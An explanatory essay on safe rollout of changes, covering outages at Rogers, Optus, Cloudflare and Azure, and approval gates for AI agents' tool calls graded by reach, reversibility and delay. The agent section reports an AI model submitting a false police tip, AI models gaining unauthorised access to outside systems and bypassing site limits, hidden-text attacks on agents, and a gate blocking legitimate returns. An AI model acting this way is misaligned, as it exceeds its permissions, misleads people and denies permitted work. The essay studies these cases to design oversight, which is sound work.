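Long waits don't have to reduce the number of changes a company makes. In AWS's pipelines, the next change enters the first stage as soon as the previous one has moved on, so several changes are rolling out worldwide at once. Each one arrives later, but they don't accumulate into one large release.

Pausing releases can cause changes to accumulate. AWS avoids releasing at night and at weekends, when staff respond more slowly, but warns that if the permitted hours are too short, changes pile up and the next release becomes riskier. This happened to Microsoft on 30 September 2026, when a temporary pause on operating-system updates to some of its network gateways expired. Many updates resumed together, and the restarting gateways overwhelmed the service that supplies their settings, which an earlier change had already slowed. The problem spread to more than 30 regions.

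Some of those gateways also reported that they were healthy before they had loaded their routing settings. The update then moved on to the backup gateways, and some customers lost their connections. Another Microsoft system had sent its health signal too early in the Front Door outage nearly a year before. Checking that the routes had loaded would have removed this weakness, which a longer bake would only have hidden.

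Slower propagation also delays corrections. According to Microsoft's *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, a change takes up to 20 minutes, and any change submitted meanwhile waits in a queue. A customer who notices a mistake at once may therefore need about 40 minutes to get the correction everywhere. Removing outdated pages from the network's caches also takes up to 20 minutes for each batch of 100 addresses, so clearing 256 pages can take about an hour, which is a problem for a news site that has published something false.

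Waiting is worthwhile only if it tests something. Amazon's *Going faster with continuous delivery* describes an internal study that found changes took an average of 16 days to reach customers after a programmer finished them. Changes spent almost 14 of those days waiting for someone to start a build, a test or a release. No customer was using the new code then, so the delay gave Amazon no evidence about the code.

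A system can wait a day before making a new configuration its last known good copy, because nobody needs the fallback to be updated within minutes. It keeps the previous copy in the meantime. The drawback is that a rollback would lose a day of customers' changes. After the October outage, Microsoft accepted a similar tradeoff for some of its own critical services by moving them to a separate set of servers that run on day-old configuration.

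Security fixes are the hardest case, because attackers may learn of a flaw at the same time as the company does. In the example with a 1/t tail, if leaving the flaw open costs an expected €5,000 an hour instead of €500, the best wait falls from 6.4 hours to about two. But engineers write urgent fixes in a hurry, and if that raises the chance of a latent fault from 2% to 10%, the best wait rises to 4.7 hours. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage, which began as a response to a newly published flaw, is an example of this risk.

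AWS handles urgent fixes by shortening the bake time while keeping every stage. Its most senior engineers must review the code, the urgency and the risk. The team reduces the release to the smallest change that solves the problem, and people watch the rollout, which normally runs unattended. This seems a better compromise than skipping stages. Even a ten-minute stop in one region catches a fault that appears within five minutes, and a small change that experts have read is less likely to contain a fault that takes longer to appear.

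## Safeguards for changes that cannot be tried on a small share first

A ten-minute stop in one region helps only if the change can be made in one region first. A change to the rules that feed routes into the core of a phone network affects every customer at once. Engineers can still check such a change before it runs, redesign it to run in stages, or set the equipment to undo it automatically. If the change fails anyway, the equipment needs an older configuration to fall back on, and engineers need a way to reach the equipment to repair it. The Canadian phone and internet company Rogers had almost none of these safeguards in place in July 2022.

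### Rogers, 8 July 2022

Rogers carried mobile calls, home internet and business traffic over one shared core network. Distribution routers collected the traffic and passed it to core routers, which sent it towards its destination. The distribution routers also learned routes to the rest of the internet, which then had more than 900,000 address blocks. A filter limited how many of these routes reached the core routers.

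Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for Canada's telecoms regulator, traces the outage to the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade of the core:

1. At 4:43 a.m. Eastern time, while tidying up the configuration, staff deleted the filter from the first distribution router.
2. The standard settings on those routers allowed internet routes into the internal routing system, and only the filter had held them back. The routers now sent the core far more routes than it could process.
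3. The core routers had no limit on how many routes they would accept. They ran out of memory and processing power and crashed.
4. Mobile, home phone and internet service stopped across the country. More than 12 million customers lost service, including the company behind Interac e-Transfer, a common way to send money in Canada.

Cloudflare's route leak in Miami in 2026 began in a similar way, when an engineer deleted a list and the remaining rule allowed everything.

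Rogers's engineers normally reached their routers over a management network that ran on the same core. The operations centre had no connection from another provider, and most staff used Rogers phones. Staff took over two hours to reach the operations centre, and nearly five hours passed before Rogers sent other companies' SIM cards to its remote sites.

The engineers could not read the crashed routers' error logs. They had also made several changes that night, so they did not know which one to reverse. They first focused on the core routers, where the damage was, and took about 14 hours to trace the cause to the distribution routers. Then they let phones reconnect gradually, because millions of phones registering at once could have overloaded the network again. According to Xona Partners, the outage ended at 7:00 the next morning, 26 hours after it began.

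Emergency calls were the most serious loss. A phone can use another company's network for an emergency call if it loses its own network's signal, but Rogers's radio towers were still transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete the call. Rogers took almost four hours to alert the companies that run the 911 system.

### Why earlier successes did not make the sixth phase safe

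Rogers used an algorithm to rate the risk of each change. It rated the start of the upgrade "High", later phases "Medium", and the sixth phase "Low", because earlier phases had gone well. The "Low" rating meant staff did not need a laboratory test or approval from senior engineers.

Five successes would be weak evidence even if all the phases were alike. A type of change that fails 45% of the time still succeeds five times in a row about once in 20 attempts:

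0.55^5 ≈ 0.05.

So five successes rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 45%.

A bigger problem is that the phases were not alike. The filter was in place during the first five, so their success did not show how the core would behave without it. Similarly, the shop's voucher code passed its rollout because no voucher had yet reached it.

A risk rating should also reflect how much harm a failure would do, which earlier successes do not change. If a phase has a 1% chance of taking down the core and a good record justifies halving that estimate, the expected number of customers cut off falls from 120,000 to 60,000, which is still far too many for an untested change.

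Rogers has since replaced the algorithm. Xona Partners concludes that the new one would have rated the deletion "High". The new algorithm lowers a rating when a change has passed a laboratory test, according to Xona Partners. This is a better reason to lower a rating, because the test is evidence about the change itself.

The Australian operator Optus had a similar failure on 18 September 2025 while upgrading 18 firewalls, which TelSoc says Optus had assessed as low risk. The first 15 upgrades succeeded and the sixteenth failed (Surfing Complexity, *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, 2025). According to RNZ (2025), Optus gave its contractor Nokia incorrect instructions, and Nokia chose a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting calls. iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reports that the company's measurements looked normal after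 the change because nobody specifically monitored emergency calls.

Optus upgraded its firewalls one at a time, so it had the stages that Rogers lacked. But 15 successful upgrades rule out only failure rates above about 18%, and stages help little without a signal that shows the harm.

### Checking a change against a model

A network model is a program that takes the configuration of every router, adds the proposed change, and calculates which routes each router would then hold. Engineers compare the result with rules such as "every site can reach the DNS servers". They can check a worldwide change this way without affecting real traffic.

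The model catches only the problems its rules cover. A model of Rogers's network would have shown the internet's routes entering the core, but a rule about which destinations are reachable would have passed the change, because in the model a core with more routes can reach at least as much as before. To catch the problem, the model would have needed a rule about the number of routes or a realistic figure for the routers' memory.

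A laboratory test with real routers could have revealed the crash even if nobody had thought of such a rule. But the test routers would have needed a full list of internet routes, which a small laboratory network might not have. Xona Partners considers the two main difficulties of such testing to be imitating the production network and simulating enough kinds of fault. Rogers also used routers from two manufacturers, which differ in some default behaviour, so testing only one kind could easily have misled engineers.

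A checking program can also share the mistake it is supposed to find. CrowdStrike's validator, for example, expected the same 21 values as the faulty rule. Rogers also audited its changes, but the audit did not flag the deletion.

Cloudflare now checks changes to its own code against rules it calls the Codex. AI reviewers flag code that breaks the rules, and a person must then look at it again. One rule requires every service to check that the systems it relies on are in an expected state. Cloudflare says the rules would have stopped its November and December 2025 outages before release. That is plausible for November, but the December bug was many years old, so the reviewers would have caught it only if Cloudflare had also run them on code that nobody was editing.

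### Redesigning the change so that it has stages

Some changes reach everyone at once only because of how the delivery system works, as Cloudflare's internal settings did in 2025. After that year's outages, Cloudflare started a safety programme called Code Orange and gave it priority over all other work. The company announced on 1 May 2026 that the programme was complete.

The main product of Code Orange is a system called Snapstone, which packages a configuration change and releases it gradually. It monitors the network's health at each step and reverses the change automatically if something goes wrong. Teams could do this before, but each had to set it up for itself, and many did not. With Snapstone, a team can define any unit of configuration to release this way, including a data file like the one behind the November outage or a switch like the one behind December's.

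Cloudflare requires each team to decide in advance which measurements indicate success, how fast the rollout should go and what to do if it fails. Software goes first to Cloudflare's own employees, then to non-paying customers, and then to everyone else.

Cloudflare is also dividing its services by customer. Workers, the service that runs customers' own programs on its network, now consists of separate copies for different groups, and one copy handles only free customers. A faulty release should therefore affect only a small share of customers before the system reverses it. Free customers experience more of the faults, which seems fair for a free service as long as they know about it. Cloudflare triggered more than 50 such releases in seven days, so the extra stages have not stopped it from making changes often.

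Snapstone protects only the configuration that teams have put into it, and they find the dangerous kinds through risk reviews or incidents. Some internal changes therefore still go out everywhere at once. In February 2026, while Code Orange was under way, a job written for the programme deleted customers' address blocks.

Cloudflare published accounts of at least six of its outages between June 2025 and February 2026. As of 25 October 2026, it had not published an account of any later outage. This is encouraging, but the company began the programme after an unusually bad few months, so some improvement was likely anyway.

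A gradual delivery system would not have solved Rogers's problem, because one distribution router without a filter may be enough to flood the core. Rogers instead decided to build a second core, at a cost of $261 million, so that mobile and fixed-line customers would no longer depend on the same routers. Engineers can then change one core and wait before changing the other. Xona Partners points out that the separation does not help if Rogers upgrades both cores at the same time. It also notes that many large operators accept the risk of a single core because two cost more and are harder to run.

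### Reverting unless someone confirms

Many routers can undo a configuration change automatically. The engineer applies the change with a time limit of, say, ten minutes, and the router keeps a copy of the old configuration. If the engineer doesn't log in again and confirm the change within that time, the router restores the old configuration. The timer runs on the router, so it works even if the change has cut off everyone who could repair it.

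An automatic revert protects against harm only if the harm appears and someone notices it before the timer ends. Rogers had not set up automatic reverts on either type of router, and Xona Partners is unsure whether they would have helped on the distribution routers. The answer may depend on how quickly the core failed, which Xona Partners reports inconsistently. It writes in one place that the core began to fail within two minutes of the filter's deletion, but its timeline has the routes overwhelming the core after 15 minutes. If the core began to fail within two minutes, an engineer with a ten-minute timer would probably have lost access before confirming the change, and the router would have restored the filter. If it took 15 minutes, the network would have looked healthy when the engineer was due to confirm.

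A longer timer catches slower faults but prolongs any outage that begins early. With a one-hour timer, a change that immediately cuts off a site keeps it offline for an hour unless someone can reach the router.

Engineers can also confirm a harmful change if they check only that they can still log in to the router they changed, because the harm may be on another router, as it was at Rogers. A better check before confirming is a test call or a page load from a customer's side of the network.

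The timer can cause trouble when two routers must change together. Suppose an engineer gives both ends of a link a new password, confirms the change on one, and loses contact with the other. When the timer runs out, the second router restores its old password, the passwords no longer match, and the link fails. The engineer should confirm neither change until both ends work.

Restoring the old configuration also may not restore the service. If the flood of routes has already crashed the core routers, they still have to restart after the flood stops, and millions of phones still have to reconnect.

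### Keeping the old configuration

A server that receives a configuration it cannot read has three options. It can keep using the previous one, which Cloudflare calls failing stale. It can fail open, letting requests through without the check that needed the configuration, or fail closed, refusing them.

Failing stale, or continuing with the last stored configuration, is usually best because that configuration was working shortly before. On 30 September 2026, restarted Azure network gateways could not fetch their routing settings from an overloaded central service. According to Microsoft, they applied their stored copies after about 30 minutes of failed attempts. Connections came back at 22:36 UTC, more than three and a half hours before engineers finished repairing the central service.

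The 30-minute wait before falling back was probably too long. A gateway that falls back too soon may use outdated routes during a brief interruption, but these gateways had no usable routes while they waited.

If there is no old copy, engineers have to choose whether the check fails open or closed, and the better choice depends on what the check protects. Suppose a fifth of the requests to the shop's website come from bots. If the bot check fails closed for an hour, the shop turns away 800,000 genuine requests to stop 200,000 from bots. Failing open is better unless letting in a bot's request does more than four times as much harm as turning away a customer's. For a check on who may read medical records, perhaps one request in 1,000 is improper. Failing closed then blocks 999 proper requests for each improper one, but a hospital may well prefer that to letting a stranger read a patient's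 file.

Cloudflare reviewed its critical services case by case and expected to let customers choose, for some of them, whether a failure would take their website offline or leave it unprotected. The owner of a website under attack might rather have it offline for 25 minutes than lose its protection.

Failing stale also leaves outdated permissions in force, as slow copying between regions does. It works only if the server recognises that the new configuration is bad, which Azure Front Door's servers failed to do in October 2025, and still has the old one after a crash. Tiwari and colleagues report that Microsoft has fixed the defect that made those servers discard their stored settings. If one customer's settings fail a check, the server discards only that customer's settings.

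Microsoft has also separated the process that accepts new settings from the processes that serve customers. Tiwari and colleagues explain that if the first crashes, the others keep running with their existing settings but cannot receive new ones until it recovers.

A limit on how much a machine will accept is a simpler form of the same idea. If Rogers's core routers had stopped accepting routes at a maximum number, they could have kept using the routes they already had. Xona Partners believes this alone could have prevented the outage, and Rogers has since set such limits. Like prefix limits between networks, they have to be well above normal use.

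### Independent access for repair

Rogers has built a separate management network and connected its operations centre through other providers. It has also given its crisis staff SIM cards from competitors.

Security checks can block a repair as effectively as a broken network. In both of Cloudflare's late 2025 outages, its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. In the November outage, customers who were not already logged in also could not reach their settings to route around the fault, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile was down.

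Cloudflare now has backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services. Previously, only a handful of people could use the emergency route, and it gave them few tools. Opening it to more people speeds up repairs but gives attackers more accounts to steal, so a company should record each use and review it afterwards.

It is hard to tell from a diagram whether repair access is independent of the main network. Facebook had a separate repair network, and it failed anyway. Engineers can check by listing everything a login needs, including the name lookup, the identity check and the phone that receives a code, and then trying to log in with the main network disconnected. They also need to be able to reach logs during an outage. Rogers's staff would have found the cause sooner if the routers had sent their logs to a place that did not depend on the core network.

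### Guards that rarely run

Ordinary code runs millions of times a day, so its common faults soon appear. A safeguard's code may run once a year, in an emergency, under conditions that nobody has tested. It can therefore contain a fault that stays hidden until the emergency triggers it.

| Guard | What it was for | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's audit tool, 2021 | Blocking dangerous commands | A bug let the command through |
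| Phones' emergency switch to another network, Rogers, 2022 | Completing 911 calls when a network fails | Many phones stayed with Rogers because its towers were on |
| Cloudflare's off switch, December 2025 | Disabling one rule | Caused errors on 28% of the company's web traffic |
| Azure Front Door's recovery process, October 2025 | Restarting servers from stored settings | Discarded the settings, so that recovery took about 4.5 hours |
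| Health check on Azure's AI services in Sweden, September 2026 | Restarting broken copies of a program | Restarted overloaded copies again and again |

In the Swedish case, each copy of a program had to connect to a database to pass its health check. When a surge of traffic used up the available connections, the copies failed the check and restarted. That left fewer copies to handle the same traffic, so more of them failed. Engineers added computing power, but that didn't help. The service recovered after nearly six hours, once they removed the database connection from the check.

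The table is a biased sample because safeguards that work rarely get long public write-ups. It still shows that the presence of a safeguard is weak evidence of protection if nobody has seen it operate. Even a safeguard that has worked in earlier incidents can fail, as Cloudflare's off switch did.

Engineers can estimate how much regular tests reduce this risk. Suppose changes elsewhere in the system have a 10% chance of breaking a guard each year. After five years without a test, the chance that it is broken is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If engineers test it every year and repair any faults they find, it is broken about 5% of the time on average. With monthly tests, that falls to about 0.4%.

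Rogers had held drills before its outage, but they did not reveal that staff lacked other companies' SIM cards or that the operations centre had no backup connection. Afterwards it ran "tabletop" drills, in which people talk through an imagined emergency. Xona Partners recommends also holding drills for specific failures, such as the loss of routing or DNS. Participants in a tabletop drill can discover that nobody knows whom to call, but they will tend to assume that their phones work. According to CRTC's *Telecom* (2024), a letter from the regulator, Rogers has confirmed that it implemented all the measures.

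Microsoft's drills on Azure Front Door break real components. Engineers have crashed the process that accepts new settings, to check that the other processes keep serving traffic and that a protective block on further changes starts within ten seconds. They have also simulated failures in several regions at once. In February 2026 they simulated losing all of Front Door, and Microsoft's critical services switched to their alternatives without affecting traffic. Tiwari and colleagues say the drills also exposed unusual cases that the designers had missed.

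Cloudflare began with exercises for small teams, then held a drill on 7 April 2026 in which more than 200 people practised using the emergency access. Automation can check every day that the access still works, but engineers need practice to use it under pressure.

Deliberately bad inputs test whether a guard rejects what it should, which ordinary use rarely does. Front Door's Food Taster constantly processes good configurations but almost never bad ones, so Microsoft includes faulty settings in its drills. Microsoft also uses fuzzing to generate invalid combinations that its engineers might not think of. Neither method would have helped with the .de outage, where the checks detected the fault but people did not act on the warnings.

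## Approving AI agents' actions by reach, reversibility and delay

Rogers's staff made several changes on the night their network failed, and an AI agent can make as many in a minute or two. An agent is a program in which a language model reads a request, chooses an action, looks at the result and chooses the next action. Each action is a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out, such as "write this text to that file". Tool calls can also change databases, send email and submit forms on other organisations' websites.

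A gate between an AI agent and its tools can run each call at once, hold it for a while or send it to a person for approval. Unlike a health gate, it acts before the call has had any effect. The simplest gate lets the agent read anything but requires a person to approve every change. This soon becomes tiresome, because many changes are easy to undo. Several researchers have therefore proposed gates that grade each action by how well someone could reverse it.

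### Grades of reversibility

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent. The other three classes resemble those for bulk deletions: reversible (creating a file, which the agent can delete), compensable (booking a ticket, which it can cancel for a fee) and irreversible (settling a payment).

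The paper is about users who change their minds while an agent is working. It argues that better planning can't remove the consequences of an action that has already happened, since no planner can unsend a delivered email. In its experiments, agents worked through simulated tasks such as arranging a trip, then received instructions that contradicted something they had already done. Agents that went back only to the earliest conflicting step did about as well as agents that started again, but starting again wasted 14.6 times as many steps. The practical lesson is to leave irreversible steps until last. If an agent organising a conference checks the budget and drafts the invitations before it sends anything, a change of date in the meantime requires little rework.

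Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, define five classes and suggest a rule for each. The examples in the last column are simplified.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Run it | Reading a file |
| R1, restorable | The old state is on record, the agent's account can write it back, and nobody outside has seen the change | Run it, then notify someone | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
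| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Booking a ticket with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Changing who has access to a system |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses information, destroys something for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or make up for | Never run it without a person's authorisation | Sending a customer list to an outsider |

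Having a way to undo an action is not enough to make it R1. A log may record a setting's old value, but the agent's account may not have permission to restore it. Deleting a public message removes it from the website, but people who have read it still know what it contained, so publishing it is R4.

The gate looks up each tool in a registry, then applies rules based on the call's details. It treats an unknown tool as R4. A database query that starts with SELECT, the command for reading, does not automatically count as R0, because it can call a function that changes data. A company can lower some calls to R1 by saving the old state first. The gate applies the original class unless it receives confirmation that the copy exists before the call runs.

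Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, take a different approach, in which a program searches for a way back before each call runs. People first write down which tools reverse which others, under what conditions and with what loss. The program combines these statements with the current contents of the database and tries to build a sequence of actions that would undo the agent's proposal. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. If the person who wrote the statement gave a cancellation a confidence of 0.95 and its fee a loss of 0.1, the step scores

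0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855.

A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible payment lowers the score even when the other nine steps are harmless edits. In the tests, POLAR refused any change that scored below 0.80 or could not be fully undone.

The tests used simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with six AI models. POLAR raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, it raised the scores of four of the six models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it usually lowered scores on shop tasks. One model's shop score fell from 0.455 to 0.213, and POLAR blocked that model 150 times from processing returns of delivered goods, although customers may have legitimate reasons to return them.

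Even the airline gains may come from simple caution rather than from the search. When the researchers accepted only exact reversals, which none of the airline's tools offers, POLAR blocked almost every change. One model gained 0.087 under that restriction, compared with 0.080 with the full system.

### How reliable the grades are

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools that AI agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to software. It labels 62% of them R0 and 21% R4. AI systems helped draft the labels, and Sufi reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 ratings from this review, 75 matched the registry's labels, 67 were higher and six were lower.

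This shows how much the grade depends on assumptions. The differences came partly from whether an outsider might see the change and who could carry out the repair. The result doesn't measure accuracy, because the reviewer was not independent and the sample had a far larger share of difficult classes than the registry.

Toolmakers can also label their own tools, for example as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels to their classes, 118 of 481 tools got a different class from the one in the registry. Under the toolmakers' labels, 20 tools that need approval under the registry would run without it, and 41 that don't need approval under the registry would require it. Ten tools classed as irreversible in the registry had read-only labels.

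The researchers also tested some of the undo methods. In one test, an agent edited a file and then a colleague edited it. Restoring the copy from before the agent's edit also erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A program that merged the versions kept the colleague's edit if it was in a different paragraph from the agent's, and otherwise left the decision to a person.

Git, the system most programmers use to record changes to code, has a similar problem. The usual command for undoing an agent's latest change removes whichever change is most recent. If a colleague has added one in the meantime, the command removes the colleague's change from the record and leaves the agent's in place. An action can therefore be R1 when the gate approves it and stop being R1 an hour later.

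### How often agents act irreversibly

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model, Claude, to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents. Claude classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

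The 0.8% of calls judged irreversible comes from a period when software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code. The share is probably higher in sales or finance. Claude also judged each call alone, so it could not detect a series of harmless steps that together have an irreversible effect. The estimate could also be too high, since some of the actions may have been simulations.

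At this rate, an agent that makes 200 calls an hour around the clock would take about 38 irreversible actions a day.

### The Philadelphia tip

A reversible mistake still does lasting harm if nobody notices it in time. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page.

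Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then perform them. According to the company's account, quoted by Hutchinson (2026) in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The instructions covered the harms someone had anticipated, and submitting a form is not destructive in the ordinary sense.

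Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". According to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The tip did little harm only because a filter that Anthropic did not control had stopped it.

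This action would probably fall into a different class under each scheme. Zhai and colleagues class an email followed by a correction as compensable, and a false tip seems similar. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, so their gate would have required a person's approval if it had recognised the form as a delivery. R4 seems the better grade here. A phone call the next morning would have repaired nearly everything, but after 72 days detectives who believed the tip could have questioned people because of it.

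The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes their real-world impact as minimal. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). This restriction is crude but sensible for tests that can use copies of websites instead.

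### The backlog

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour around the clock, and mistakes of a certain type do no visible harm for 14 days, the onset delay in Google's quota failure of June 2025. Before the first sign of trouble, the agent will have taken

200 × 24 × 14 = 67,200 actions.

If an agent takes about 67,000 actions in two weeks and one in 1,000 is wrong, about 67 will do harm. Stopping the agent on day 14 does not stop the harm from earlier mistakes, because each takes 14 days to show. A mistake made on day 13 will not show until day 27 unless someone finds it first. An engineer who makes five changes a day would make only 70 in the same two weeks.

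The backlog equals the rate of actions multiplied by the total delay, so each day that harm goes unnoticed adds as much to it as each day before the harm begins. At 4,800 actions a day, a delay of 72 days, which is how long the Philadelphia tip went unnoticed, would produce a backlog of 345,600 actions.

Most tool calls only read something or fail visibly, so fewer than the full 67,200 are a concern. If one call in 20 has delayed effects, that leaves 3,360. Errors in those calls may not be independent, because copies of the same model with the same instructions tend to make the same mistake, much as identical servers crash on the same file. A gap in the instructions could make every action of one type wrong.

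A lack of complaints during those 14 days is no evidence that the agent avoids this type of mistake, because an agent that made it every time would draw no complaints either. A company that widens its agent's permissions after a week without complaints would repeat Rogers's error of lowering a risk rating because earlier phases had gone well.

### Three questions for the gate

A better gate would ask three questions about each action:

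1. How far could it reach? This is its blast radius, in people, machines or records.
2. Who could reverse it, and at what cost?
3. How soon would a mistake become visible?

Combining reach, reversibility and delay into a single score would hide which safeguard an action needs. A change that reaches every customer but shows its faults in seconds needs a small trial. A change that destroys the only copy of one file needs a backup or a person's approval. If a mistake would take months to show, the approval gate should limit how many such actions accumulate and schedule a check.

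The gate can therefore work through these rules:

- If the action changes nothing outside the agent's own working copy, run it.
- If it can run on a small share first, run it there and treat the rest as a separate action.
- If nobody could reverse it cheaply by the time a mistake is likely to be noticed, ask a person.
- If a mistake could show up after the agent has finished, count the action against a cap and schedule a later check.

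An unknown answer counts as the worst one. The third rule combines reversibility with delay.

| Action | Reach | Who can reverse it | When a mistake shows | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a private draft | One file | The agent, from a saved copy, until someone else edits the file | Usually when the owner next reads it | Save a copy and run |
| Change the address of the shop's website, with a TTL of 24 hours | Every customer | The shop, but wrong answers can survive for a day | Slowly, as caches expire | Shorten the TTL a day ahead, then ask a person |
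| Email 40,000 customers | 40,000 people | Nobody, though the shop can send a correction | Within hours, if people complain | Ask a person, send 400, then hold the rest |
| Delete 800 unused accounts | 800 customers | The shop, during a grace period | Perhaps not until a customer next logs in | Ask a person, disable the accounts, delete them later |

The file edit is easy to approve only because the file is private. The same tool could edit a configuration file that every server loads within seconds, so the approval gate has to check the file's location as well as the tool's name. An agent's edit to that configuration file should go through the same staged rollout as an engineer's.

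The DNS change reaches every customer, so the agent first lowers the TTL to five minutes, and the gate holds the address change until the old TTL has passed. The person who approves it should see the old and new addresses and proof that the new one serves the shop's website. After the change, the gate can query the authoritative servers immediately and check customers' traffic five minutes later.

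**The email** is irreversible for each recipient, but the agent can send it in stages, starting with a trial of 400 of the 40,000 recipients. If the link is wrong in every copy, the trial limits the harm to those 400. A mistake that affects one customer in 500, such as a blank where a first name should be, has only a 55% chance of appearing in the trial. If only one affected customer in ten complains, the chance of receiving a complaint during the trial falls to about 8%. A person or another program should therefore read the finished messages.

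The deletion becomes two actions. The agent disables the accounts at once, much as in Zalando's scream test, and deletes them after a grace period. Before the deletion, the gate checks whether any owner has asked for an account back. Some people shop only before Christmas, so the grace period should be a little over a year. The request to the approver should include the words "800 customer accounts".

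### Holding, capping and checking later

During a holding period, the action waits in a queue and a person can cancel it. A 30-minute hold makes a mass email reversible for 30 minutes. The hold helps if someone reads the queue or if new information arrives, such as a message from the user that the date has changed. The gate must repeat its checks when the hold ends. Amazon's DynamoDB outage in 2025 happened because a delayed program relied on an outdated check.

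Delaying an action cannot reveal harm that appears only after the action has run. If Google had held its faulty quota policy for a day without loading it anywhere, it would have learned nothing about the crash. Delayed harm calls for a limit on how many actions can be in effect before their results are known.

Such a cap counts the actions whose effects are not yet visible. Once the agent reaches it, new actions of that type must wait until older ones have passed their checks. In the long run, the agent can act no faster than

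permitted rate = cap ÷ delay.

| Delay before a mistake shows | Highest steady rate with a cap of 500 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6,000 an hour |
| 1 day | about 21 an hour |
| 14 days | about 36 a day |
| 72 days | about 7 a day |

An agent that takes 200 such actions an hour would reach the cap after two and a half hours and then wait almost two weeks. The wait is long because the agent acts without feedback, and the company can shorten it by finding a faster check. A test that exposes the fault within a day would raise the limit from 36 to 500 actions a day.

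The company can base the cap on how many mistakes it could repair. If one repair takes 15 minutes and four people could each spend two eight-hour days on repairs, they could fix 256 mistakes, so a cap of about 250 is reasonable. The cap should cover all agents together, because ten agents with a cap of 250 each could leave 2,500 mistakes. It should also limit the number of people or records affected, since one call can delete hundreds of accounts.

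When an action runs, the gate schedules the later check and records what to look at, when, and who should receive the result. A service outside the agent has to keep this record because the agent's session may end within minutes. For a changed database column, the check might come after the next quarterly report. The saved copy of the old data must last beyond the date of the check so that it can still be restored if the check finds a problem.

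Scheduled checks find only the problems somebody expected, so companies also need to search past actions for others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that such a search can miss cases. The company scanned about 141,000 records of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. In August 2026 it came across tests the scan had left out, and they included a fourth case, from January.

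Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that remained. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

For the Philadelphia tip, a simpler check would probably have been enough. A weekly list of the forms the model had submitted to outside websites would have included the tip in July. If the list was too long to read, someone could have started with the forms sent to police, courts and hospitals.

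### Objections to the gate

People who see too many requests for approval stop reading them. Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to more than 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns against 5% for new users, so they may not be careless. Anthropic thinks they have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is a reasonable way to supervise edits to code, but interrupting the agent after it has sent an email doesn't recall the email.

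Reversibility classes do not solve this problem on their own. Waghmare and Sufi applied their gate to 2,158 recorded runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that separates reading from writing. Saving old copies of files removed only one of those approvals, because few of the actions changed private files.

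Their gate did better than the simple rule against attacks in which hidden text tells an agent to do something harmful. In the 29 successful attacks where the researchers could identify the harmful action, the gate would have required approval for that action every time, and the simple rule would have done so in 18. The 11 extra cases all depended on the gate treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data.

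The study allowed no budget for R2 actions, so it probably overstates how often a well-designed gate would ask. If a company lets its agent give up to €200 in refunds a day, a person need not approve each one. The company should also ask only when a mistake would be expensive enough. Suppose an approval costs €1 of someone's time, one action in 500 is wrong, and the approver catches half of the mistakes. Asking is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than

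€1 ÷ (1/500 × 1/2) = €1,000.

If tired approvers catch only a tenth of the mistakes, the figure rises to €5,000. Trivial requests therefore make the important ones less useful. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8%, an agent making 200 calls an hour would interrupt someone 1.6 times an hour if only irreversible actions needed approval. That seems manageable for one agent but not for fifty.

Waiting also slows the agent down. If each of those 1.6 actions has a 30-minute hold and the agent does nothing meanwhile, every hour of work brings 48 minutes of waiting. An agent that continues with other tasks loses much less time, which is another reason to leave irreversible steps until last. POLAR's results in the simulated shop suggest that refusing an action outright is worse than delaying it. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user for confirmation, but they withheld its comparative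 results because their records conflicted. Asking is probably better than refusing when a customer wants to return a coat, since the customer can say yes.

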